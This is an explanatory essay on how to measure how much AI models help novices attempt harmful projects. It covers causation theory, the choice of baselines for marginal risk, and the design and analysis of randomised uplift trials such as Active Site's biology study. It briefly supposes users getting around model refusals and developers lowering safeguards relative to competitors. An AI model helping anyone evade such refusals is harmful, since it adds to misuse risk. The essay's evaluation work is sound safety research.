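An outcome can depend on an action that has no physical connection to it. In Hall's example, Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target, and Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, yet the fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never learns of it, and nothing passes from Billy's plane to hers. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing.

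Naming the solvent for the novice is production, because the novice reads the name on a screen, writes a shopping list and buys the bottle. Now suppose the novice already knows the solvent, and someone has used a prank message to call away the school technician, who would have refused to hand it over. The message is a case of double prevention, because it stops the technician from stopping the novice. The project may depend on the message as much as it did on the name in the first case, but the message contributes nothing to the work at the bench.

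The difference affects what evidence an evaluator needs. Information usually leaves traces in the attempt, such as a line from a transcript that turns up later in the novice's notes. These traces show that the novice used the answer, but not that the novice needed it. When a safeguard is disabled, even a complete record of the attempt may not show whether disabling it mattered. Hall changes his story so that the enemy pilot's base would have ordered him home. Billy's shot then makes no difference, although Billy and Suzy do exactly the same things. Similarly, whether the prank message mattered depends on what the technician would have done without it, and an evaluator can estimate that only by studying the technician.

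Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, distinguishes whether an effect depends on its cause from how sensitive that dependence is to other circumstances. The novice's success depends on the prank only if the technician is strict, no colleague is covering and the cupboard is open. A test of a disabled safeguard on one strict technician is therefore weak evidence about schools in general.

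Hall also shows that dependence doesn't always carry through a chain of events. Billy sees Suzy about to throw a rock at a window and runs to stop her, but he trips, and she breaks the window. The breakage depends on the trip, because he would otherwise have stopped her. The trip depends on his running to stop her. But the breakage doesn't depend on his running, since she would have thrown the rock anyway.

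The same mistake is easy to make about safeguards. Suppose a developer filters mentions of the solvent out of a model's training data, someone responds by publishing a worksheet that names it, and a novice succeeds by using the worksheet. The success depends on the worksheet, which would not exist without the filter. It doesn't follow that the filter caused the success, because without it the model would have named the solvent and the novice would have succeeded anyway. An evaluator has to compare the full sequence of events with the filter to the full sequence without it.

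In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) counts these cases as causation when someone stops a safeguard that is already preventing something, but not when they remove it before it has begun to prevent anything. By this rule, breaking the lock on a cupboard that the novice is pulling at would be a cause of the success, and sending the technician home before the novice arrives would not. The distinction may well match how people talk, but the same number of novices could get the solvent in both cases.

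### The model lacked the knowledge rather than what?

"The novice failed because the model didn't know the solvent" doesn't specify what the model would have done instead. Several philosophers treat such alternatives as part of causation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists three versions of this view, which specify an alternative to the effect, to the cause, or to both. Schaffer defended the version with both in *Contrastive causation* (2005). On his view, a full causal claim has four places, as in "this cause rather than that one led to this effect rather than that one."

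*Contrastive Causation in the Law* (Schaffer 2011) describes how a court decides whether a breach of duty caused some damage. The court imagines lawful conduct in place of the breach and asks what would have happened. In the case of the night-watchman with arsenic poisoning, the judge compared the doctor's absence with proper treatment rather than with, for example, a doctor who came and gave the wrong drug.

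Suppose again that 10% of novices finish when the model admits that it doesn't know the solvent, and 15% when it names the right one. The table adds invented figures for two other responses:

| What the model does | Novices who finish | Difference from admitting ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that it doesn't know | 10% | – |
| Knows but refuses | 11% | 1 point |
| Gives a partial answer, such as a shortlist of solvents | 13% | 3 points |
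| Names the right solvent | 15% | 5 points |

A refusal might lead to more successes than an admission of ignorance if some novices infer from it that the answer exists and is worth looking for. The missing knowledge prevents one, three or five successes per hundred novices, depending on the comparison, and measuring each figure requires its own experimental group. The figure of five comes from a comparison with a model that answers freely. A developer who already trains models to refuse such questions and is deciding whether to filter the data as well needs a comparison with an unfiltered model that refuses.

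The refusals in that comparison should be as reliable as they are in actual use. If 40% of novices can get around the refusal, and they are otherwise like the rest, then 40% of novices succeed at a rate of 15% and the other 60% at a rate of 11%, or 12.6% overall. Filtering would then prevent 2.6 successes per hundred novices, about half as many as in a comparison with a model that answers freely.

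The effect also needs a contrast, a specific alternative outcome to compare it with. A novice who fails to separate both pigments may still have separated one of them. Missing knowledge can greatly affect how much of a project the novice completes without affecting whether they finish it.

Botterill and Lavelle (2013), in *The Absent Relata Problem*, find the accounts of Beebee, Dowe and Schaffer all unsatisfactory and recommend starting from contrastive explanation instead. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* connects the same idea with the surplus of omissions. But a contrast alone doesn't rule out Carlos as a cause. The plant did die because he stayed in Australia rather than flying over to water it, so we still need a reason to ignore that alternative.

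### Help that passes through someone else's choice

Misuse requires a person who decides to do harm. Many people feel that this decision breaks the causal connection between the harm and whoever supplied the help, and Hart and Honoré made this a rule. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) explains the rule with one of their examples. Someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. As the flames are dying, a second person deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Both acts were necessary, but Hart and Honoré hold that only the second caused the forest fire, because a later voluntary act that exploits the situation prevents the earlier one from counting as a cause.

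They make an exception when the earlier act provides an opportunity that people are known to commonly exploit. For example, leaving a car unlocked overnight in New York remains a cause of its theft. It isn't clear whether this exception applies to a language model. Developers plainly foresee misuse, since they test for it before release. But attempts at serious harm are rare and may happen only once in many millions of conversations, so "commonly" doesn't seem to fit.

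The High Court of Australia limited the idea of an intervening act in *March v Stramare* (1991). At about one in the morning, a driver parked a truck along the centre line of a six-lane road in Adelaide to load it, leaving its hazard lights on. Mr March, who was drunk and driving too fast, ran into it. The trial judge held both men responsible and put 70% of the blame on March. An appeal court treated March's conduct as the real cause, but the High Court restored the trial judge's decision. Chief Justice Mason reasoned that a later wrongful act doesn't break the chain of causation if the defendant's negligence created the risk of that act and the injury came about in the ordinary course of things.

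The reasoning applies only partly to misuse, because March was careless and didn't set out to exploit the truck. Deliberate misuse is less a part of the ordinary course of things than carelessness is, but it is closer to the risk that a safeguard is meant to reduce.

Lipton doubts that, even in everyday thinking, a deliberate act always stops an earlier factor from counting as a cause. In Hart and Honoré's example, someone negligently leaves a lift shaft open, and a lad posing as the operator invites a person to step in. We blame the lad, Lipton argues, but we might also say that leaving the shaft open was a cause of the injuries. He thinks what matters is whether a factor made the outcome more likely. A driver might speed for a while, slow down and later have a collision at a junction. Without the speeding, the driver would not have been there at that moment, but the speeding didn't make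 a collision more likely. For the same reason, a model that delays a novice until a shop happens to restock the needed supplies hasn't provided uplift, even if that novice would otherwise have failed.

Three words help distinguish these cases. A model causes an outcome in the narrow sense if it brings the outcome about with no informed choice by anyone else in between, for instance by misleading a user who doesn't know what they are making. It enables the outcome if someone else chooses to pursue it and would have failed without the help. It facilitates the outcome if that person would have succeeded anyway, but with more time, effort or money.

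Whether an answer enables a success or only facilitates it can depend on a deadline. Suppose an answer saves each novice two weeks in an eight-week trial. A novice who would have finished in week seven now finishes in week five, so the answer only facilitated the success. A novice who would have finished in week nine now finishes in week seven, before the trial ends, so the answer enabled the success. Researchers can see both effects if they record completion times as well as successes.

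### Which disputes change a number

Two evaluators who disagree about whether an absence of help can be a cause will still report the same success rates from the same trial. The one who follows Beebee will write "because" where the one who follows Schaffer writes "caused". Neither McGrath's norms nor a ruling that the novice's free choice defeats the model's contribution would change those rates. These questions affect who should answer for the result. In *March v Stramare*, Justice McHugh agreed with the outcome but wanted to keep causation and responsibility separate, using the but-for test to decide causation and openly defending any further limit on liability as policy.

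Evaluators will get different numbers if they choose different contrasts or deadlines. If they differ over production and dependence, they may disagree about whether a transcript is enough evidence or whether someone must also test the safeguard.

The user's free choice belongs partly on both lists, because help can affect whether people try at all. Suppose that without the model, 100 people would attempt a project and 10% would succeed, which makes ten successes. With the model, the project looks easier, so 200 equally able people attempt it and 15% succeed, which makes 30. A trial that sets everyone the task would measure the rise from 10% to 15%. Applied to the original 100 people, that rise predicts only five extra successes instead of 20. The other 15 come from the additional people who chose to try. Their free choice may well reduce the developer's share of the blame, but their successes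 still have to be counted.

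## Choosing what the model is compared with

A model's uplift, or how much it adds, depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose that 30% of novices finish the pigment project with a new model, while 5% would finish with no tools, 20% with internet search, and 28% with the best existing open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The new model's uplift is then 25, 10 or 2 percentage points. A critic could correctly quote the first figure and the developer the last, so an evaluator has to name the baseline when reporting uplift.

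The figures differ because each has a different baseline. Search adds 15 points over having no tools, the existing model adds 8 points over search, and the new model adds 2 points over the existing one. The 25-point figure is the sum of all three gains, so 23 of those points were available before the new model came out.

The example assumes that 30% finish with the new model whether or not they can also search. Real tools may help more in combination, so both groups need the same tools except the one being tested. If the people with the model can also search and the others have nothing, the difference between the groups measures the combined effect of the model and the search engine.

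A close baseline also needs a much larger trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators need about 35 people per group for the 25-point difference, about 300 for the 10-point difference and about 8,000 for the 2-point difference.

### Which decision each baseline serves

The table uses the 20% as the success rate for search without AI features, and adds an invented rate of 45% for novices who can call a chemist.

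| Baseline | Uplift of the new model | What the comparison helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 25 points | How much the model could do for someone cut off from other help |
| Search without AI | 10 points | How much society should spend on defences now that AI exists |
| Search as it now is | Under 10 points if AI features help | Whether to offer the model to people who use no other chatbot |
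| Existing open-weight model | 2 points | Whether to publish the new model's weights |
| Human expert | −15 points | Whether the model can replace scarce expertise |

Almost everyone who wants to finish a project has some tools, so the top row is a poor guide to most releases. It matters mainly for a downloaded model run without internet access.

According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), misuse studies on weapons and cyberattacks typically compare a model's output, explicitly or implicitly, with what people can find online. Quantitative risk models also often use a baseline without AI. For example, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk when nobody uses a language model.

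A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what people would use without it, which may be a mixture of tools. If 60% of novices would use search and 40% would use the existing open model, and the groups are otherwise alike, 23.2% would finish without the new model. The new model's uplift is then 6.8 percentage points.

A closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, is a less stable baseline than an open one, because its developer can later add safeguards or withdraw it. Anyone who publishes a model's weights because a closed model already gives the same help can't take them back if the closed model stops giving that help.

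The negative uplift in the last row is not reassuring by itself, because few would-be attackers have an expert to help them. The comparison in that row also differs from one that often appears in model reports, between the model's own test score and experts' scores. That one measures what the model knows, without anyone receiving help. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines need more rigour and transparency even for that purpose.

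### Marginal risk in release decisions

The idea of marginal risk gained ground in AI policy through a 2024 debate about whether developers should publish model weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the risk of an open model must be measured against its substitutes.

Other industries already reasoned this way. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, cite a principle of European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than existing ones. They add that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute (total) risk because catastrophes are too rare to provide good data.

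*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it gave more weight than before to "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI did this because it could do little about an open model after release. Its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as harmful as they could make it, but compared it with other open models that they had not fine-tuned in this way. An attacker could fine-tune those models too, so the comparison is more likely to overstate what gpt-oss adds than to understate it.

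Some developers' safety policies also take competitors' models into account. Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

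Williams and colleagues doubt that a developer can usually make that judgment, because the developer sees a competitor's capabilities and safeguards only from outside. The risk may also grow with the number of people who use an unguarded model, and two models together may do more damage than either does alone. For example, if one model can identify the right solvent and only the other can explain why a strip has smudged, a novice who needs both answers would succeed only by using both models.

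Overdetermination is a problem here as well. If two equally capable models are available without safeguards, each has zero marginal risk relative to the other. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and only a 10% chance of making such an AI safe. The first developer to build one determines the outcome. With these invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe is about 89% with three developers and about 86% with two, so each developer could truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points. The example is about an AI acting on its own, but the arithmetic is the same for misuse.

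Many evaluations omit the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that model reports don't consistently compare the model with people, even where that is highly relevant. The standard asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why and to supply another point of comparison. Even a report that includes a comparison can mislead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that estimates of marginal risk need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish.

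### A trial with twenty people

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with a named baseline, Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. The trial tested whether an early version of Beam, the company's first open-weight model, would help novices more than Kimi K3 did to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project.

An outside firm recruited people with no education in science or engineering beyond school. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, under aliases that hid which model was which. Reflection AI excluded a 21st person, who did not finish. Participants had five hours and could use only their assigned model. An expert marked each participant's plan against 14 weighted pass-or-fail criteria. These made up 80% of the score, and the rest depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence of stages.

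| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |

One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The means and the counts of zeros imply that only two other scores were above zero, one of about 10 with Kimi K3 and one of about 4 with Beam.

Reflection AI read the result as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam. It also wrote that, because the sample was small and one score was so extreme, the only safe conclusion was that neither model gives novices "material bio uplift".

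The data barely support the claimed advantage. The gap between the means is this large because the two highest scores were in the same group. If we split the same twenty scores at random into two groups of ten, the two highest would fall in the same group 9 times in 19. So even if the models were identical, a gap at least this large would appear by chance almost half the time.

The broader conclusion has a different weakness. It is about what both models add, but nobody in the trial worked without a model. Reflection AI has a partial answer. Scores can't fall below zero, so the ten people who averaged 0.4 with Beam gained at most a tiny 0.4 on average, whatever they would have scored without it.

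Results from ten people are limited evidence about novices in general. If one novice in four could score 56 or more with Beam, a group of ten would still contain no such person about 6% of the time, so the trial can't confidently rule out a rate nearly that high. The conclusion is weaker still for Kimi K3, because one participant in ten did reach 56. That person might have done so with a search engine or might have needed the model, and only a group without AI could have helped to tell which.

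The median score of zero isn't conclusive either, because a few capable users can do great harm even if the typical user makes no progress. Reflection AI also doesn't say what score would have counted as material, so readers can't check its use of the word against a threshold set in advance.

Reflection AI acknowledges most of these limits. It states that the result is not statistically significant, that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and that the study covered a single pathogen. It treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several. The trial does support the conclusion that most novices of this kind made no measurable progress in five hours with either model.

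### When the baseline moves

Reflection AI's release rule requires that Beam add no material risk relative to comparable open-weight models. The company's own test results show why the choice of comparison matters. On 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, one point above Kimi K3 but 30 points above a reference score that is itself above the median for expert biologists. All thirteen models in the comparison beat that reference score. A developer who compares each new model only with the others would see almost no change, even though they all outscore the median expert on this test.

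Small increases can add up to a large one when each model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose that 20% of novices finish a task using search, and that developers then release twelve models, each of which adds 2 points to the previous model's success rate. A rule that forbids any release from adding more than 5 points would allow all twelve, and the success rate would rise by 24 points to 44%. If every model were compared with the original 20% instead, the same rule would block the third, which is 6 points above it. A trial would probably miss any single increase, because detecting a 2-point difference takes thousands of people.

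In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials, one of whom called this the "boiling frog" problem. The change can also be sudden. Williams and colleagues describe how one developer dropping its safeguards could lead many others to lower theirs at the same time, each citing the first.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they meant. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar choice between standards fixed at a point in time and assessments of what each model adds.

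The argument for a fixed baseline is that the number of successful attacks depends on everything AI has added across all releases. A fixed baseline also prevents developers from using one another's models to justify their own releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls comparing each open model with the last a slippery slope that could lead to exponential growth in risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that developers might also include in the baseline models they only expect competitors to release, and that each could then behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

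The argument for a current baseline is that withholding a new model doesn't undo what has changed since 2023. If the developer of the twelfth model keeps it private, the success rate stays at 42%, so the decision prevents a rise of 2 points, not 24. Measuring every model from the same starting point also counts the same help many times. The twelve models would have uplifts of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 24 points, which add up to 156, though the success rate rose by only 24.

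A current baseline also needs a date. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research estimating that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, keeping a leading model's weights private mostly delays when a similarly capable open-weight model becomes available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore treats marginal risk partly as delay and measures it separately for each kind of actor.

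Both arguments are sound, because they concern different decisions. A developer deciding whether to release a model should know what the release would change, which a current baseline shows. A limit on how much help with misuse society will tolerate must stay the same as models improve, so it needs a fixed baseline. Evaluators can report both figures. The harder problem is that many small releases by different companies may together exceed a fixed limit, and no company can reverse the total alone. Alaga and Chen recommend preparing to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

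### When search includes AI

A comparison group with "only the internet" used to have no AI. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and word processors and programming tools contain language models too. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed observed that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants. So a comparison group always has some technology, and people may stop calling a tool AI once they are used to it.

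Suppose AI answers raise the success rate of novices using search from 20% to 26%. The new model's uplift over search then falls from 10 points to 4, although neither the model nor the novices have changed. Two trials with an "internet-only" group, run three years apart, may therefore measure different uplifts for equally helpful models.

Whether the AI answers belong in the comparison depends on the decision. They should stay if the question is what the new model adds to the tools people already use, and they should go if the results will be set against a pre-AI threshold. Removing them is a matter of definition as well as enforcement. Evaluators have to decide whether a ban on AI covers the summary above the search results, the chatbot on a shop's website and the writing assistant in a browser. (A participant who opens a forbidden chatbot is breaking the rules of the group, which is a different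 problem.)

Practitioners suggested giving participants restricted laptops or blocking sites across the network. They also proposed standard sets of permitted tools for common settings, and a written account of the technology the model is supposed to replace. Even strict blocking can't recreate the internet of 2023, because many web pages now contain text written with AI, and participants may have learned how to approach a task from a chatbot last year.

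If the budget allows, evaluators can run two comparison groups, one using search with AI features blocked and one using ordinary search. In the example, these groups would reach 20% and 26%, and the group with the new model would reach 30%. The evaluators could then report that the model adds 4 points to current search and that AI as a whole adds 10 points to search without AI features. If they can afford only one comparison group, they should at least record the search engine, its settings and the dates, so that readers can tell which of the two figures the trial measured.

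## Running a randomised trial of people with and without the model

Once evaluators have chosen a baseline, they can measure uplift by randomly assigning some people to use the model and the rest to use only the baseline tools. Before participants start work, the evaluators must decide who takes part, what task people attempt, which result counts most, how to assign people to groups, how to control what each group can use, who scores the results and how to analyse them.

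Paskov and colleagues grouped the problems that practitioners described according to the kind of validity at risk. Internal validity concerns whether the model caused the difference between the groups. External validity concerns whether the result holds for other people, settings and models. Construct validity concerns whether the organisers measured what they meant to measure. Protecting one kind can weaken another. A locked-down laboratory, for example, makes it easier to attribute a difference to the model, but people don't work there as they would elsewhere.

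*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial that dealt with most of these problems. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran it with Active Site, a research nonprofit, from June to August 2025, and published the results in February 2026. The 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

### People, task and outcome

Organisers of a misuse trial can't recruit would-be attackers, so they recruit stand-ins such as students, whose motives and incentives are different. Cost can widen the gap. One practitioner wanted to study lawyers but settled for law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. Organisers can address this by defining whom the participants represent and limiting their conclusions to such people. For its trial, Active Site accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates,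 half came from biological fields, and those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115 on a scale with a mean of 100. The results therefore apply to able beginners, many of whom had studied some biology.

Participants' skill with AI also affects the result. One practitioner expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Organisers can measure this skill at recruitment, balance the groups on it, or train everyone. Active Site gave all participants four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups.

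The task has to resemble the real one closely enough for the result to matter, but organisers can usually study only one route to a goal. A model that doesn't help on that route may still help on another. Practitioners suggested asking experts beforehand how well the task represents the real one. One also suggested letting AI agents try it first, which could cheaply expose flaws in the design.

The materials organisers provide determine which kinds of help they can detect. If they give our spinach novices only the right solvent, both groups already have the answer, so a model that names it gives no advantage. Active Site avoided this by setting goals without methods and having participants choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. It used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically separate.

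Evaluators also need to name a primary outcome, the result they will base their main conclusion on, before they see any data. If they compare two groups on five unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, and the model has no effect on any of them, at least one difference will look significant about 23% of the time. Active Site's primary outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Someone who fails at any of the three can't complete the workflow, so this outcome is close to what matters for misuse. But few novices achieve it, so the team also recorded success at each task, including a warm-up in measuring liquids and a final exercise in measuring RNA, and tracked progress through the steps within tasks.

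### Assignment and access

Random assignment protects the comparison only if nobody can predict or change it. An independent statistician assigned Active Site's participants using a public source of random numbers and a time the team had registered in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the result. Staff could not see the assignment list.

Kelly and colleagues recommend that trials with fewer than 500 people also balance the groups on AI skill and expertise, by randomising in small blocks within each level. Active Site balanced only the morning and afternoon sessions, to ensure there was enough laboratory space. The groups still had similar laboratory experience, but 12 people in the group with models had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 3 in the other group. Chance can easily produce a difference like this, and if it had any effect,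 it probably favoured the group with models.

Participants can help people in the other group after assignment. If a novice with the model tells a friend without it which solvent to use, the difference between the groups shrinks. Organisers can keep the groups apart, as Active Site did by giving them separate spaces. Where people normally work together, as in a school, organisers can assign whole classes instead of individuals.

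Participants assigned to work without the model may also use one anyway. A practitioner pointed out that this is a greater danger than in a drug trial, where the comparison group probably can't obtain the drug. Active Site gave participants laptops that blocked AI sites and AI summaries in search results, and let them read discussion forums but not post. It also banned study at home, which was harder to enforce. Researchers can also monitor participants and, after the trial, let them admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Rewards for success make participants try harder, as real attackers presumably would, but also give them a reason to cheat.

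In Active Site's exit survey, 65 of the 76 people in the internet-only group said they had never used an AI tool during the study, 4 admitted using one at least once, and 7 gave no answer. Leaving out the four did not change the conclusions. Some people may have lied, but we can estimate how much secret use would shrink the measured difference. Suppose 10% of people finish the task with the model and 5% without it, and a fifth of the comparison group secretly use the model to full effect. The comparison group's rate rises to 6%, and the measured difference falls from five points to four. If all 11 people who admitted use or didn't answer had used AI throughout, Active Site would have underestimated the effect by about a seventh.

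### Scoring and analysis

When a trial compares a model with no model, participants know which group they are in, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. Organisers can hide the groups from participants if both groups get a model, as Reflection AI did with Beam and Kimi K3. In either kind of trial, they can hide the groups from the people who score the work. At Active Site, participants labelled their samples with codes, two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected them, and the team mixed samples from both groups before testing them.

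Registering the analysis in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever method gives the result they want. They may still have good reasons to change the plan, and readers can judge those reasons only if they know about the changes. Active Site replaced its original statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. It also lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the sessions had ended, because it had supplied participants with too little material to reach the original one. Active Site made both changes before the analysts knew who was in which group, so it could not have chosen them to favour either group.

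Active Site used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from the models. That suits a study of misuse, since a model that hinders attackers is not a safety problem. But a one-sided test at the 5% level is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one, which matters when comparing this trial's P-values with those from other trials.

### What Active Site found

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The one-sided P-value was 0.759, so if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

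| Outcome | With models | Internet alone | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

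Every interval includes zero. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result based on so few successes. If two more people with models had completed the core tasks, that group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% against 6.6%.

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in an unplanned analysis to use more of the data. The estimate for each task drew partly on results from the others, and the analysis allowed for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that people with language models are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the models help at all. The raw ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, but the combined analysis put it at 1.32 because the group with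 models had done better on most of the individual tasks. Combining results this way is reasonable if language models help about equally with every task, but less so if they help with cell culture and hinder cloning.

People with models also got further through the tasks. The team tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people with models than without reached the step. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, apparently from a different count.) The 21 results depend on each other, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps put the probability that the models helped people progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. In cell culture, people with models succeeded about six days earlier on average.

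In the chat transcripts, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may explain why faster starts did not produce more successes in cloning. People who used the models first requested materials sooner than the others, but requested the right materials at about the same rate. The models' lack of correct answers may have been an enabling gap, but the trial can't show that, because nobody received the right answers. Testing it would have required a third group with the models and a correct list of materials.

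Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The trial's 95% interval for the difference excludes the predicted rise of 15 points, but its interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the predicted ratio of 2.25. So the result firmly contradicts the forecast of 27%, but it doesn't show how much the forecasters overestimated the models and how much they underestimated the difficulty of the tasks.

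### Everyone, or only those who kept attending

Researchers can analyse all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, or only those who followed the protocol. Hong and colleagues did both. Their per-protocol analysis covered 128 people, nearly all of whom had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. People who finished all five tasks early also qualified. The two analyses give visibly different results for cell culture. The last row of the table is the first row minus the second.

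| People analysed | With models | Internet alone | Difference | One-sided P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Per protocol | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |
| Those left out | 2 of 13 | 2 of 12 | | |

Most of the people left out had not succeeded, whichever group they were in, so including them dilutes the difference. The model can influence who keeps attending, so the per-protocol result can mislead, even though it might seem more relevant to misuse because a determined attacker would not drop out after a week. Suppose that ten of every 100 spinach novices complete the task with or without the model, but that the model encourages weaker novices to persist. If 90 of those with the model stay to the end and 70 of those without it do, the per-protocol success rates are 11% and 14%. The model then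 appears to lower the success rate, although it changed only who stayed.

Active Site lost similar numbers from each group, which makes a large bias of this kind less likely but doesn't rule it out, because different sorts of people may have left each group. The full-sample analysis was the registered primary one and should carry more weight. The per-protocol P-value of 0.025 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it would be about 0.05 on a two-sided test, and the team didn't adjust for testing four secondary outcomes, one of which was cell culture. Kelly and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, which neither result meets. The models may well have helped people grow cells, but one trial with these numbers doesn't establish that they did.

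### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For a comparison of two success rates, p₁ without the model and p₂ with it, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the term in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the square of the difference is 0.0025. The trial therefore needs about 430 people per group, or 860 in all. With the stricter threshold of 0.005, it needs about 730 per group.

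Active Site planned for about 75 people per group because it expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, much higher than the actual rates. It based those figures on assumed rates for each task. For people without models, the assumption was close for cell culture (53% against an actual 55%) but far too high for cloning (58.5% against 18%) and virus production (42% against 12%). Given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

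A larger pilot would have shown how hard the tasks were. Organisers can also give people more time, or choose an outcome that more of them achieve, although an easier outcome is usually further from the harm they want to assess. Comparing the model's effect between two kinds of people takes roughly four times as many participants as measuring its overall effect.

Money is one limit on such trials. In an account of the trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a member of the team put its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 860 people would cost nearly $11 million, though the real cost would be lower because most of the costs were fixed. The team member considered skilled staff a tighter constraint than money, since the trial occupied four people for more than a year.

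Researchers can study far more people by using a product's staged release as the trial. If the order of release doesn't depend on who the users are, researchers can compare people who have the product with those still waiting. This works for outcomes that employers or developers already record, such as how much code people write. It is much less useful for studying misuse, because nobody has a reliable record of who attempted a harmful project and succeeded.

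### When a trial finds no difference

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. If the models had really doubled the odds of completing Active Site's core tasks, a trial of the same size would still have shown no significant difference about two times in three. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could therefore get one by recruiting too few people.

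An equivalence test removes this incentive by reversing the burden of proof. Researchers set a margin beforehand, the largest effect they would consider unimportant. They then assume that the true effect is at least that large, and conclude that it is smaller only if the data contradict this assumption. A full equivalence test checks for important effects in both directions, but only the upper side matters for misuse. Researchers therefore calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups and check whether its upper end falls below the margin, which is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 5% level.

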